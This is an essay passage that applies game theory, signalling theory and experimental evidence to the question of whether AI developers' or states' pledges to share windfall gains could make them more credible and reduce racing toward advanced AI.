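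Dennis and colleagues think that sharing could reduce competition. If a leading AI state credibly committed to sharing useful technologies and part of its financial windfall with other countries, those countries might gain more by cutting their own AI investment than by entering a risky race they could lose.

Dennis and colleagues focus mainly on countries outside the frontier of AI development. In January 2025, that frontier consisted primarily of the United States and China. It is easier to persuade a country with little chance of winning to stay out of the race than to persuade China to slow down. Dennis and colleagues also consider sharing between the main competitors, in a scenario where the United States becomes extremely dominant and offers other states limited, conditional benefits to reassure them about their basic economic and security interests. They expect this to be politically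 harder and to create greater security problems.

There appears to be no documented case of a developer or government citing a rival's sharing pledge as a reason to slow down. This is only weak evidence that pledges don't work, because few developers or governments have promised their rivals anything substantial.

### Do smaller prize gaps make people more careful?

Sports and laboratory contests offer some evidence on how people respond to a gap between prizes when they can trust the organiser to pay. Tournament theory, the economic theory of such contests, predicts that competitors will try harder when finishing ahead brings a larger reward.

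Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, tested this on 44 drivers in 28 races from the 1990 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series. The prize gap, measured as the difference between the average winnings of the top 20 finishers and those of everyone behind them, averaged $11,400. For each extra $1,000, drivers finished about 1.1 places better on a measure that also accounted for the speed of the race. Nearly all of this effect came from races with below-average gaps, where drivers finished about 4.8 places better for each extra $1,000. Above the average, a larger gap made almost no difference.

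The researchers also counted caution laps, which drivers complete at reduced speed while crews clear debris from the track. They are a rough measure of accidents and unnecessary risks. Across all races, the number of caution laps had no clear relationship with the prize gap. But when the gap was more than one standard deviation above average, each extra $1,000 in the gap was associated with about 4.5 more caution laps, an increase of over 10%. In the other races, each extra $1,000 was associated with about 5.5 fewer caution laps.

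If AI developers behaved like these drivers, narrowing an extreme prize gap could prevent accidents without much loss of performance, but narrowing an ordinary gap might not improve safety. However, only three races had gaps well above the usual range, so there is very little evidence for the finding about extreme gaps. Becker and Huselid urge caution and report that the effects on safety weaken considerably if they include the Daytona race, which had the largest prizes.

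*Prize Structure and Performance* (Humphreys and Frick, 2019), a much larger study, found the same effect on speed. Across 1,114 NASCAR races from 1975 to 2009, average speeds were higher when prizes were more unequal. The study adjusted for the number of caution flags, so its result doesn't show whether drivers also took more dangerous risks.

Evidence from other contests is mixed. Lynch (2005) describes a study by Ehrenberg and Bognanno in which professional golfers played better when prizes were larger, and another by Orszag that found no such relationship in different data. In a laboratory experiment by Bull and colleagues, economics students tried about as hard as the theory predicted when evenly matched, but in uneven contests the weaker players tried harder than predicted.

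That last result casts doubt on the race model, in which a laggard gives up as soon as overtaking stops being worthwhile. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players also took more risks when they were behind. If real laggards persist for longer than is worthwhile, the prize gap would have to shrink further before the leader could safely slow down. But none of these contests included the risk of a disaster that would ruin every competitor, and that risk might make people more careful than the drivers or students were.

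### Paying only for restraint

A pledge to share gains only if the other side holds back can discourage racing more than an unconditional one, provided the promiser can check whether the other side did so. The laboratory in the earlier example values its own victory at 100 and its rival's at 20. Suppose it has a 50% chance of winning if it races and a 20% chance if it holds back. The table compares two promises the rival could make to share benefits worth 30 if the rival wins, ignoring the danger of disaster.

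| Promise to the laboratory | Expected value of racing | Expected value of holding back | Gain from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| 30 whatever it does | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| 30 only if it holds back | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 30 only if it holds back, with a 40% chance of payment | 60 | 45.6 | 14.4 |

The unconditional promise also rewards the laboratory for racing and losing, which makes it less effective at discouraging racing. A conditional promise that the laboratory thinks has only a 40% chance of being kept discourages racing slightly more than an unconditional one it fully trusts.

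Two competitors who can make such offers may still fail to bargain their way out of the race. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, show why this can happen even when the offers are public and binding, cost nothing to arrange, and depend on actions that a court can observe. Their example concerns contributions to a public good, but the same payoffs can describe two laboratories, A and B, that choose whether to hold back or race. Each entry in the table gives A's payoff and then B's.

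| What they do | No offers | Each offers 2 for the other's restraint | A changes its offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.8, 2.2 |
| Only A holds back | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Only B holds back | 4, −1 | 2, 1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| Both race | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without offers, each laboratory does better by racing, whatever the other does. If each promises to pay the other 2 for holding back, neither can gain by racing, so both can hold back. But laboratory A can do better by making a different offer.

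In the last column, B still promises A 2 for holding back, but A now promises B 1.1 for each laboratory that holds back, including A itself. A's promise effectively fines A for holding back, which cancels part of B's reward. A will now race no matter what B does. B's best response is to hold back, which leaves it with 0.1 while A gets 2.9. B could do the same to A, so the original pair of offers isn't stable.

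Jackson and Wilkie calculate what each player could secure if it alone could make offers. In this example it is 3, or as close to 3 as the player likes. When both can make offers, an outcome is stable only if each player gets at least that much. Mutual restraint is therefore not stable, because the two players would need a total of 6 and it gives them 4.

Conditional pledges could still be useful. Earlier economists found that similar offers could produce full cooperation, because their models let each player pay only for what the other did. A clause that permitted payments for a rival's restraint and banned other side deals would apply the same restriction. The order of the offers may also matter, since *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds more scope for efficient outcomes when two players take turns making offers than when they make them at the same time. Jackson and Wilkie also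 get different results with three or more players, so their example of two laboratories may be too pessimistic about an industry with several developers.

Competitors could instead make their restraint conditional, without changing how the prize is divided. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to copy the most successful strategies. Unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, but a disaster may wipe out an unsafe winner's gains. When the chance of this is between about 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads even though society would be better off if everyone developed safely.

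Before each race, the two developers can agree to develop safely, and a developer that breaks the agreement suffers a penalty that slows it down. At moderate levels of risk, the most successful cooperative strategy is to develop safely with a partner that has agreed to do the same, race against one that refuses, and punish one that cheats. Refusing to agree therefore doesn't let a developer exploit a rival that follows this strategy.

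Han and colleagues find that these agreements reduce unsafe development where it is harmful, whether the other developer or an outside institution punishes violations. If punishment isn't very effective, some developers sign and then cheat. The researchers think safety agreements have an advantage over the windfall clause because ordinary contracts could enforce them, while the clause would need substantial new legal mechanisms.

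The model may understate how hard it would be to reach a voluntary agreement on the most dangerous AI. In the model, a disaster wipes out the unsafe winner's gains but doesn't destroy its rivals, so developers can safely leave some competitors outside the agreement. If one unsafe system could ruin everyone, a single developer that refused to sign could put all the others at risk.

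## Can a pledge show who intends to keep it?

A rival may put the chance of payment at only 40% because it thinks about 40% of developers in the leader's position would share voluntarily after winning. If a sincere pledger could do something that an insincere one wouldn't, the rival could trust the sincere pledge completely, and that pledge would have its full effect on the race.

### A cost that only some will pay

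In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) explains how an action can reveal a hidden quality. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others 2, and an employer can't tell them apart. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but less productive workers must spend more money, time and effort to get it. They spend the equivalent of 1 on each unit of education, while the more productive workers spend one half.

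Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers will go without education if 2 − y < 1. The more productive ones will get it if 2 − y/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y is between 1 and 2. If y is 1.5, getting an education would leave a less productive worker with 0.5 and a more productive one with 1.25, compared with 1 for going without. The employer can therefore judge workers' productivity from their education, even though education doesn't increase it.

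This works only because education is easier to get for the workers the employer wants to find. If it were equally hard to get for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

A sharing pledge needs a more general condition, because the two kinds of pledger may also gain different amounts from being trusted. Let B be what a pledger gains if its rival trusts it, and C what it pays to send a signal. The signal separates sincere pledgers from insincere ones if

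C(sincere) ≤ B(sincere) and C(insincere) > B(insincere).

A signal shows who is sincere only if sincere pledgers find it worth sending and insincere ones do not. In Spence's model, all workers gain the same amount from impressing the employer, so they only have to differ in how hard the signal is for them to send. In a race, an insincere pledger gains more from being trusted than a sincere one does, which makes the condition harder to meet.

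### Why a bluffer will pay more

Suppose a developer gains benefits worth 16 if a rival trusts it. A sincere developer later hands over the promised share, worth 6, and keeps 10. An insincere one keeps all 16. A developer might try to prove its sincerity by accepting a loss at the start that would hurt either kind equally.

| Cost paid at the start | Sincere pledger's net gain | Insincere pledger's net gain | Who would pay it |
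|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 11 | Both |
| 12 | −2 | 4 | Only the insincere |
| 18 | −8 | −2 | Neither |

No such cost can separate them, because it would have to be at most 10 for a sincere pledger to accept it and more than 16 to deter a bluffer. A cost of 12 would attract only bluffers. The same problem appears in the race model of Bova and colleagues. In the earlier example of a pledge of half the prize, being trusted is worth about 0.25 to a leader that would share and 0.32 to one that wouldn't, so only a bluffer would accept a cost of 0.3 to be trusted.

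If breaking the promise carries a penalty of k, by contrast, an insincere developer gets 16 − k by breaking its word and 10 by keeping it, so it does better to keep its word whenever k is above 6. With a penalty of 7, for instance, breaking the promise leaves it with 9. A sincere developer never incurs the penalty and still gets 10.

Both kinds of developer therefore make the pledge, and both pay. The rival still doesn't know which kind it faces, but it can count on the money either way. It can't learn from the pledge how the winner would use its power, because a ruthless winner would pay too.

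The penalty has to be likely as well as large. If the developer thinks there is only an even chance that anyone would impose it, the penalty must be above 12. Penalties from different sources can add up. A loss of reputation worth 2 wouldn't be enough on its own, but it would be if combined with a fine of 5.

Patell and Guest prove similar results for promises not to attack. In their model, a restrained state and an aggressive one both want to avoid a preventive war, and the aggressive state gains more by avoiding it. The aggressive state will therefore accept any initial loss that the restrained state would accept. A penalty for attacking prevents the attack if it is at least as large as the gain from attacking, but both states accept the penalty, so accepting it doesn't show which state is restrained.

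They find one exception, in which the aggressive state would rather fight early than leave its later advantage unused. A sharing pledge could work in the same way. Suppose the promised share includes some control over AI, and a particularly grudging developer would lose 20 by giving that up. If it gains 16 from being trusted and the penalty for breaking the promise is 17, it would lose 4 overall by keeping the promise and 1 by breaking it, so it won't make the pledge. A sincere developer still would. A pledge to give up something a bluffer values this highly can therefore show who intends to keep it, but only if the penalty exceeds everything the bluffer could gain from trust.

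### Four kinds of cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for a leader to make a commitment believable. The leader can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or tie hands by creating a penalty for not following through, such as anger among voters. In Fearon's model of threats, leaders don't bluff with either method. Sunk costs can work for a threat because a leader who is ready to fight for a territory tends to value it more than a bluffer does, and will spend more to keep it. With a promise to share gains, a bluffer is willing to spend more than a sincere leader because the bluffer plans to keep the gains.

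In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) points out that sunk costs and tied hands differ both in when the cost arises and in whether it depends on what the signaller does later. The other two combinations of timing and dependence give two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs arise later whatever the signaller does, like the cost of running a military base abroad. Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the signaller can recover them by following through. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters pays at once but suffers less if it later goes to war.

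Each kind of cost has a matching form of sharing pledge. The sizes in the table are for the example in which trust is worth 10 to a sincere pledger and 16 to an insincere one.

| Kind of cost | Sharing device | What it reveals | What it enforces | Size needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Irrevocable gift now | Sincerity, if giving hurts a sincere pledger much less | Nothing beyond the gift | Must cost a bluffer more than 16 and a sincere pledger at most 10 |
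| Tied hands | Public or contractual promise | Usually nothing, since both kinds make it | Payment of the promised share | Expected penalty above 6 |
| Instalment | Yearly payments into a fund | As for a gift, and whether the pledger is still willing to pay | Nothing beyond the payments | As for a gift, if the payments can't stop |
| Reducible | Assets in escrow, returned if the promise is kept | Usually nothing, since both kinds make the deposit | Payment of the promised share | Deposit worth more than 6 when the share falls due |

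A gift made now benefits its recipients whatever happens later, but it doesn't make the winner more willing to pay what it still owes. Patell and Guest therefore consider sunk costs a poor way for a potentially dominant state to show restraint. They see one indirect benefit, since the public might be angrier about a broken promise if the government had also wasted money on it. A developer that had spent billions advertising its generosity might face a similar reaction.

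Instalments have the same weakness, and the pledger may also be able to stop paying. Suppose a developer promises to pay 2 a year into a fund for ten years, in addition to the share of 6, and expects to win the race after three years. If it is insincere, it can pay three instalments, stop after it wins and gain 10 overall. A sincere developer would pay all ten instalments and lose 10 overall, so only bluffers would agree to the plan. Quek notes that instalments a signaller can stop may need some form of tied hands to be credible.

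Even so, yearly payments can show a rival that a developer's current managers are still willing to pay, whereas a single gift shows only what the managers at the time wanted. If the payments stop during the race, the rival learns of the change while it can still respond.

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost, as Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund does. The initial 5% of shares would be a sunk cost if the company couldn't take them back. Later additions need the board's approval, so they are more like instalments that can stop. The public announcement ties the company's hands to the extent that abandoning the plan would damage its reputation. The founders' promise to give away 80% of their stock relies on reputation alone, because they are free to revoke it.

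CSET applies the four kinds of cost to AI policy more broadly. A developer or government can tie its hands by publicly committing to test AI models, sink costs into testing facilities, or take on instalment costs by continuing to account for the use of AI chips. A developer can also take on a reducible cost, which it pays at the start and may offset later, such as the cost of research into models that are easier to interpret. These measures could reassure a rival about safety, but they wouldn't show whether the winner would share its gains.

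### Paying in advance

Quek describes a simple way to make a cost reducible, which is to carry out part of a threat or promise early. Someone who has already packed their bags can threaten to move out more convincingly, because they have less left to do. A developer could likewise hand over part of the promised share now, with the payment counting towards the total.

A bluffer that pays 4 of the promised 6 in advance will save only 2 by breaking its word later, so a penalty slightly above 2 is enough to make it pay the rest. The advance costs a sincere developer little, since it would have paid the money anyway. But the advance doesn't show whether a developer is sincere, because a bluffer would still gain 12 from trust after giving up 4.

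It is hard for a developer to show that it intends to keep its pledge, because the winnings it promises to share don't exist yet. Before the race is over, it can pay only a small fraction of what it might win, and it will lose that money if a rival wins.

### Assets in escrow

A developer could instead place valuable assets in escrow, with an independent custodian who would return them once the developer had shared its gains. In the example, a bluffer that deposited 7 would keep its promise, because breaking it would save 6 but forfeit 7.

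Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising than sunk or instalment costs because they give a state a material reason to keep its word. With escrow, a custodian already holds the state's assets, so the penalty for breaking a promise doesn't depend on voters or other countries being willing and able to punish the state. But they consider escrow speculative, and say it is difficult to decide when to return the assets, how much to deposit and how to stop a powerful depositor from taking them back.

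Deciding when to return the deposited assets is easier for a promise to share than for a promise not to attack. A state could attack once its deposit was returned, so a promise not to attack may need a deposit held indefinitely. A promise to pay a fixed sum ends when the sum is paid, and the custodian could return part of the deposit after each instalment.

The contract would also have to cover cases where the pledger loses the race. Otherwise a sincere developer might never be able to keep its promise and recover its deposit, and would have to treat the money as a sunk cost. Even a deposit returned in full is expensive if it earns nothing in the meantime. To a firm that discounts the future at 10% a year, money returned after ten years is worth about 61% less than money it can use now.

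The required deposit could be enormous. If d is 0.2, the firm that would owe $488 billion a year under the illustrative windfall clause would gain about $98 billion a year by not paying. If the obligation lasted forever, refusing would be worth about $980 billion at the same discount rate, so the deposit would have to exceed that. If the firm placed no value on the gifts (d = 1), the deposit would have to exceed $4.9 trillion. A deposit that covered only one year's saving wouldn't work, because the winner could forfeit it and never pay again.

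A developer would have to make this deposit before it won. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow along with the economy, but a winner could refuse to add to it. They also suggest depositing things that AI wouldn't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. A developer might deposit its own shares, which would rise in value if it won, but the developer could reduce their value by issuing new ones.

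They also suggest keeping AI chips in a country that the depositor doesn't control, which resembles Bostrom's idea of data centres abroad that the host country could seize. A sincere developer would lose little because it could still train and run its models remotely. The chips would be a strong guarantee while the winner's income depended on them, but a weak one once the winner could easily replace them.

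A powerful state might try to seize its deposit by force. Patell and Guest reply that the custodian could destroy the assets as soon as the state broke its promise, so the state would have to act against its adversary and the custodian at once. But a winner that stopped paying wouldn't need to attack anyone else, so it could concentrate on recovering the assets. Firms are less likely to be able to seize their deposits, but their governments might do it for them.

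Someone would also have to decide whether the winner had broken its promise. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a partial precedent for automatic penalties. Once a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Under an escrow contract, the winner could likewise forfeit the deposited assets unless the custodian confirmed payment by a certain date. This would prevent the winner from escaping the penalty by delaying, but it would make errors and false accusations more damaging. A sincere developer might refuse to deposit much if it thought a rival could trigger the penalty unfairly.

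### Signals that are cheap for the sincere

A gift can show that a developer is sincere if it costs a sincere developer much less than a bluffer. Suppose a sincere developer cares about the causes it supports and so loses only 20 cents in value for each dollar it gives them, while a bluffer loses the whole dollar. Suppose also that being trusted is worth 16 before a developer pays its promised share of 6. Paying that share costs the sincere developer 1.2, so it gains 14.8 from being trusted. A gift of 20 costs it only 4, so it still comes out ahead. The same gift costs a bluffer 20, more than the 16 it could gain by being trusted and then breaking its promise.

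Any gift above 16 and up to 74 would distinguish the sincere developer from the bluffer. Even the smallest such gift is more than two and a half times the share the developer has promised to pay later. If the bluffer also liked the causes somewhat, so that each dollar given was a loss of only 50 cents to it, the gift would have to be above 32. If both liked the causes equally, no gift could distinguish them.

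Letting someone else run the fund might be cheaper. As Larks argued, managers may want a windfall clause partly for the influence they would gain by choosing its beneficiaries. A developer could appoint independent trustees, perhaps including people its rivals trust, and give up the power to dismiss them. Managers who only wanted the money to do good would lose little, but those who hoped to use it for political ends would lose a lot. The company could still withhold the money altogether.

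A penalty for breaking the promise is even less of a burden for a sincere pledger, who never incurs it. Yoder describes Fearon's argument that a half-hearted commitment can therefore be a sign of weakness. If an honest leader would never incur the penalty, choosing a small one looks suspicious. By this reasoning, a developer that fully intends to share should welcome severe penalties, and a rival might wonder why the developer has kept the right to cancel its pledge.

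However, sincere managers can have good reasons to avoid severe penalties. They may fear that a court will misjudge them, that the company will need the money in an emergency or that the chosen causes will turn out to be harmful. The pledge may also outlast the people who made it, which is partly why Fearon thought leaders would find it harder to tie their hands over long periods.

The absence of a pledge is also hard to interpret. In Yoder's example, Britain in the late nineteenth century struggled to tell whether the rising, protectionist United States shared its preference for an open world economy. Even if the United States did, it had reason to let Britain bear the burden of maintaining that order. Likewise, a developer that wanted AI's gains to reach everyone might not contribute to a common fund if a richer competitor seemed ready to pay for it.

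Rivals would also have to agree on how large a gift is convincing. In Spence's example, any educational requirement between 1 and 2 separates the workers, but a higher one wastes more of the productive workers' effort. A sincere developer could give 20 and stop if everyone treated that as proof of sincerity. But if its rivals expected 60, a gift of 20 might not reassure them, even though no bluffer would have given that much.

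Employers can correct mistaken expectations by hiring many workers and seeing how well the educated ones perform. But if the race for advanced AI has only one winner, rival developers will have no record of whether earlier winners paid what they promised, so they will have to guess what a pledge means from smaller promises made in less extreme conditions.

### For whom is the pledge meant?

A firm may promise to share its gains to please regulators, attract staff or calm public anger, perhaps without thinking about its rivals at all. O'Keefe and colleagues presented such benefits as reasons for firms to sign a windfall clause. But the more a firm gains from other people's approval, the less a rival can learn from its signature about whether it intends to keep the promise.

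In the earlier example, a bluffing developer won't make a gift of 18 if the rival's trust is its only reward, because it loses the full 18 and the trust is worth just 16. But if the gift also earns goodwill worth 5 from regulators and recruits, the bluffer gains 3 overall. A gift of 18 then no longer shows that a developer intends to keep its pledge, and the gift would have to exceed 21 to show this. A rival that doesn't know how much the developer values this goodwill can't tell whether 18 is enough.

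Spence allows for the same complication, noting that education may bring rewards besides higher wages, such as status. He also observes that a qualification can be informative for one type of job but not another. A gift to American citizens might show that a firm cares about them, because giving it would be a greater sacrifice for a firm that didn't. It would be much weaker evidence that the firm would keep a promise to a competitor or to people in China.

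Some forms of sharing also help the pledger's business. Yoder argues that an arms control agreement is a credible sign of good intentions only if it favours the other side, since even a hostile state would sign one that improved its relative position. Similarly, a developer that offers free access to its AI may attract customers and make other companies dependent on its products, so even an insincere developer would have reason to offer it.

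Governments also face the problem that a firm doesn't speak for its home country. CSET warns that companies and governments may view the costs of a signal differently, and that officials may misread a signal if they lack context. Foreign officials may not distinguish a company from its government anyway. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao on Chinese military researchers, who treated the abilities of the AI company Google DeepMind as an extension of American state power. Officials who think that way will want to know whether the American government would let a company pay. CSET suggests that firms and governments can make their commitments more credible by sending compatible messages, so a company's promise might be more believable if that government publicly agreed to permit the payments.

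A developer could show that a pledge is meant for its rival by promising something that only the rival would like. If an American company pledged part of its winnings to China, it could expect criticism from politicians and perhaps from its own staff. The Chinese government could then be fairly sure that the company hadn't made the pledge to become popular at home. But its unpopularity would also make the pledge easier to break, and some Americans might demand that the company withhold the money. Such a pledge would need a binding contract or assets in escrow, and the American government would have to not interfere with either after the company had won.

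## What experiments on signals, promises and side payments have found

A pledge can reassure a rival only if people interpret costly signals and promises roughly as signalling theory assumes, and they may not. Political scientists have tested whether they do with surveys about hypothetical crises, and economists with games played for money. Many of the tests concern threats of war, so those provide only indirect evidence about promises to share the gains from AI.

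### Costs that receivers overlook

A costly signal can fail because the sender won't pay for it or because the receiver ignores it. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, tested both possibilities in games played for money, online and in a laboratory. A sender could support a threat by permanently giving up some money, and a receiver then decided whether to back down. Quek gave randomly chosen senders more reason to fight than other senders had. These senders paid more often, as the theory predicts, but receivers were just as likely to back down when the sender had paid nothing.

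The receivers should have been able to learn a lot from the payment, because Quek had set it at a level that only determined senders would find worth paying. Free threats deterred about half of the receivers anyway. A sincere developer might similarly make a gift that no bluffer would match and see no change in its rival's conduct.

The cost in those games was low, at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. In later experiments, Quek tested whether a higher cost would be more convincing. Each of 1,707 American adults read about Country X, which threatens war unless Country Z withdraws from a disputed territory. X backs its threat with one of the four kinds of cost, at a level of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 means "extremely costly". Respondents then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

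| Kind of cost | No cost | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 | Difference between 0 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 0.85 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | 0.46 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | 0.35 (not statistically significant) |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | 1.84 |

Only comparisons along a row are informative, because the wording evidently affected the answers. Ratings in the "no cost" column range from 3.11 to 4.45, even though none of those threats cost X anything.

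A low cost made a threat more believable only when X could recover it by following through. For the other kinds of cost, ratings were slightly lower at a cost of 2 than at no cost, though the differences could be due to chance. Quek sees this as support for Fearon's idea that a half-hearted signal suggests weak resolve. If people judge promises the same way, a developer that backs its pledge with a modest gift may look no more trustworthy than one that only talks, while even a small deposit in escrow could help. But the survey stated that X would get its money back, whereas a rival would also have to trust the custodian.

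The result for large sunk costs is a problem for sharing pledges, because a bluffer will usually pay more than a sincere developer to be trusted. If rivals judge promises the way these respondents judged threats, a large gift could reassure them even though it should not count as evidence of sincerity.

Officials seem to judge signals of resolve much as the public does. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment with decision-makers from Israel's parliament. Sunk costs and tied hands both affected how resolved these leaders and the public thought a state was. But leaders differed a good deal in how credible they found the signals, and the differences followed their general views on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. The same pledge might therefore reassure one official in Beijing or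 Washington but not another, and a change of government could undo its effect.

### Assurances from a stronger rival

A pledge to share gains is more like an assurance than a threat. Someone who accepts an assurance gives way first and then depends on the other side's restraint, much as a developer or state that is behind would if it slowed down in return for a later share.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans about an imaginary crisis in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. It promises peaceful relations if the United States agrees, and threatens to pressure American forces if it refuses. The researchers varied which country had military superiority in the region. They also varied whether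 China had kept to an earlier agreement to divide some islands with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more.

Respondents acted as policy advisers and rated the credibility of China's threat and its assurance on five-point scales. China's superior power made the threat more credible by 0.40 points and the assurance less credible by 0.18. A record of restraint made the assurance more credible by 0.34 points and had no detectable effect on the threat's credibility. This record also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist the demand. The study found no sign that superior power weakened the benefit of a record of restraint.

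This is encouraging for a developer or state that has kept earlier promises, but the effect is modest. Cebul and colleagues estimate that average confidence in the assurance rose from about 1.7 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. If the scale ran evenly from no chance to certainty, that would be a rise from 43% to about 52%. In the race model of Bova and colleagues, raising rivals' trust in a pledge of half the prize by that much (with d = 0.2) would lower the risk of disaster from 19.1% to 18.3%. The conversion is crude, but it suggests that keeping one agreement wouldn't change a race much.

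Part of the effect may also have come from something other than broken promises. Respondents who read about the poor record learned that China had bullied a neighbour, which would be worrying even without an agreement. The power at stake was also military superiority in one region, which is much less than the winner of an AI race might have.

Americans may be especially hard to reassure. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment also on a representative sample, compared hostile and friendly military moves. Respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as credible evidence of aggression, but didn't see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. If rivals judge AI developers in the same way, a generous pledge could have less effect than a single hostile act, such as poaching staff or lobbying for export controls.

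### Building trust in steps

Competitors could start with a small step rather than one large promise, and see how the other side behaves. The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed with a mathematical model that two states that really are peaceful should always be able to do this, however little they trust each other at first. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the model in a laboratory.

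Each player is either benign or hostile and knows only its own character. Both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or compete, with these payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff to a benign player | Payoff to a hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| The player competes and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both compete | 0 | 0 |
| The player cooperates and the other competes | −1 | −1 |

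The players play two rounds, and the first is worth a fraction r of the second. A hostile player might cooperate in the first round to gain trust, then exploit it in the second. First-round cooperation is therefore evidence that a player is benign only if r is high enough that a hostile player would exploit the other immediately, and low enough that a benign player would risk cooperating.

Suppose each player thinks the other is benign with probability p, below one half, and expects benign players to cooperate in the first round and hostile ones to compete. A hostile player that competes in the first round gets 2pr then and nothing afterwards. If it pretends to be benign, it gets r(2p − 1) in the first round and 2p afterwards. It therefore competes in the first round if r is at least 2p. A benign player gets r(3p − 1) + 2p by cooperating and pr by competing, so it cooperates if r is at most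 2p/(1 − 2p).

The first round has to be worth 40% to 67% of the second when p is 20%, and 20% to 25% when p is 10%. A developer would find this hard to arrange, because it can't hand over anything close to its future winnings during the race. Early gifts worth 5% of the final stakes would be too small to expose a hostile developer unless rivals put the chance that it was benign at 2.5% or less.

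As Kydd's model predicts, benign players in the laboratory recognised each other best when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated much less than the model predicts. Even the clearest signals left them with considerable doubt, so pairs of benign players often competed. Low initial trust also reduced cooperation substantially, whereas in the model the right first-round stakes would overcome it. This matters for the United States and China, which would start with little trust.

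### Would a rival notice the penalty?

A public pledge is a credible commitment only if rivals understand that breaking it would hurt the promiser. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested whether people recognise that a foreign leader is penalised at home for not carrying out a threat. They asked 1,404 American adults to imagine a dispute in 2035 over a US military base. In one version the foreign leader threatens to remove the base by force and then does nothing, and in the other the leader makes no threat.

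Respondents expected the leader to lose support at home over the empty threat. The share who thought the leader's own people would approve was 28.6 percentage points lower than when there had been no threat. The drop was 30.0 points for a dictatorship and 27.1 for a democracy, a difference that was not statistically significant. A threat raised the share who expected an attack by 23.7 points for a dictatorship and 21.8 for a democracy.

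On this evidence, foreigners wouldn't necessarily dismiss a Chinese pledge just because Chinese leaders don't face elections. But Takei and colleagues asked about threats rather than promises. If voters wouldn't mind a broken promise to a rival, the rival could presumably foresee that and would give the promise little weight.

### Do people keep promises they could break?

In the prisoner's dilemma that Charness ran in Barcelona, players kept their word only about one time in ten, but other experiments on promises have produced more hopeful results. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Charness and Dufwenberg studied a two-player game. The first player can either leave both with $5 each or trust the second. If trusted, the second player can take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and give the first a five-in-six chance of $12. Without communication, 44% of second players chose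 the generous option. When second players could first send a message, which many used to make a promise, 67% chose it. The share of first players who trusted them rose from 56% to 74%.

Players in the experiment move in the same order as in a race with a sharing pledge. If winners honoured their pledges two thirds of the time, and rivals knew it, a promise of half the prize would cut the risk of disaster from 22.9% to about 16.8% in the race model's main case (d = 0.2). However, the generous players in the experiment gave up only $4 of a possible $14.

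Charness and Dufwenberg attributed their result to guilt, since people dislike disappointing someone whose hopes they have raised. Vanberg questioned this in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008). After players exchanged messages, he gave some of them a new partner, who might have received a promise from someone else. Among players who had made a promise and stayed with their original partner, about three quarters kept it. Among those whose new partner had received a promise from another player, only a little over half were generous, although these partners had about as much reason to expect generosity. People apparently feel bound more by their own word than by their partner's expectations.

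Vanberg's result is a bad sign for promises made by organisations. A company or government may have new leaders by the time it wins. Like Vanberg's reassigned players, they would face another side that expects to be paid, but they would not have made the promise themselves. A founder who stayed in charge might feel more obliged. So might new managers who had to endorse the pledge publicly when they took office, though Vanberg's experiment didn't test this.

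People sometimes cooperate even when the stakes are high. *Split or Steal?* (Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) analysed the British television show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants secretly choose whether to split a jackpot or try to steal all of it. If one steals, the other gets nothing, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The jackpots averaged more than $20,000, and contestants chose to split about half of the time. They cooperated most over sums that were large in ordinary life but looked small next to the other amounts on the show. The winner of an AI race might similarly find it easier to give away $488 billion when it is earning $5 trillion. But the contestants chose in front of a television audience, and those who stole risked getting nothing if the other contestant also stole, whereas the winner of an AI race could keep everything without that risk.

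### Enforcement and side payments

When power is about to shift, a lack of enforcement seems to cause more conflict than a lack of information. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2017) separated the two in laboratory bargaining games. Conflict increased sharply when a player couldn't be held to an agreement that it would later have reason to break. When power was shifting, giving players private information as well made no significant difference. This supports the earlier conclusion that a developer would do better to bind itself than to try to prove its sincerity.

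Quek (2013) also tested remedies in *Rationalist Causes of War*. Enforcement reduced conflict whether it came from outside, was brought about by the players themselves, or arose as a by-product. The evidence for signals was mixed because, as in the 2016 experiments, senders behaved as the theory predicts but receivers didn't.

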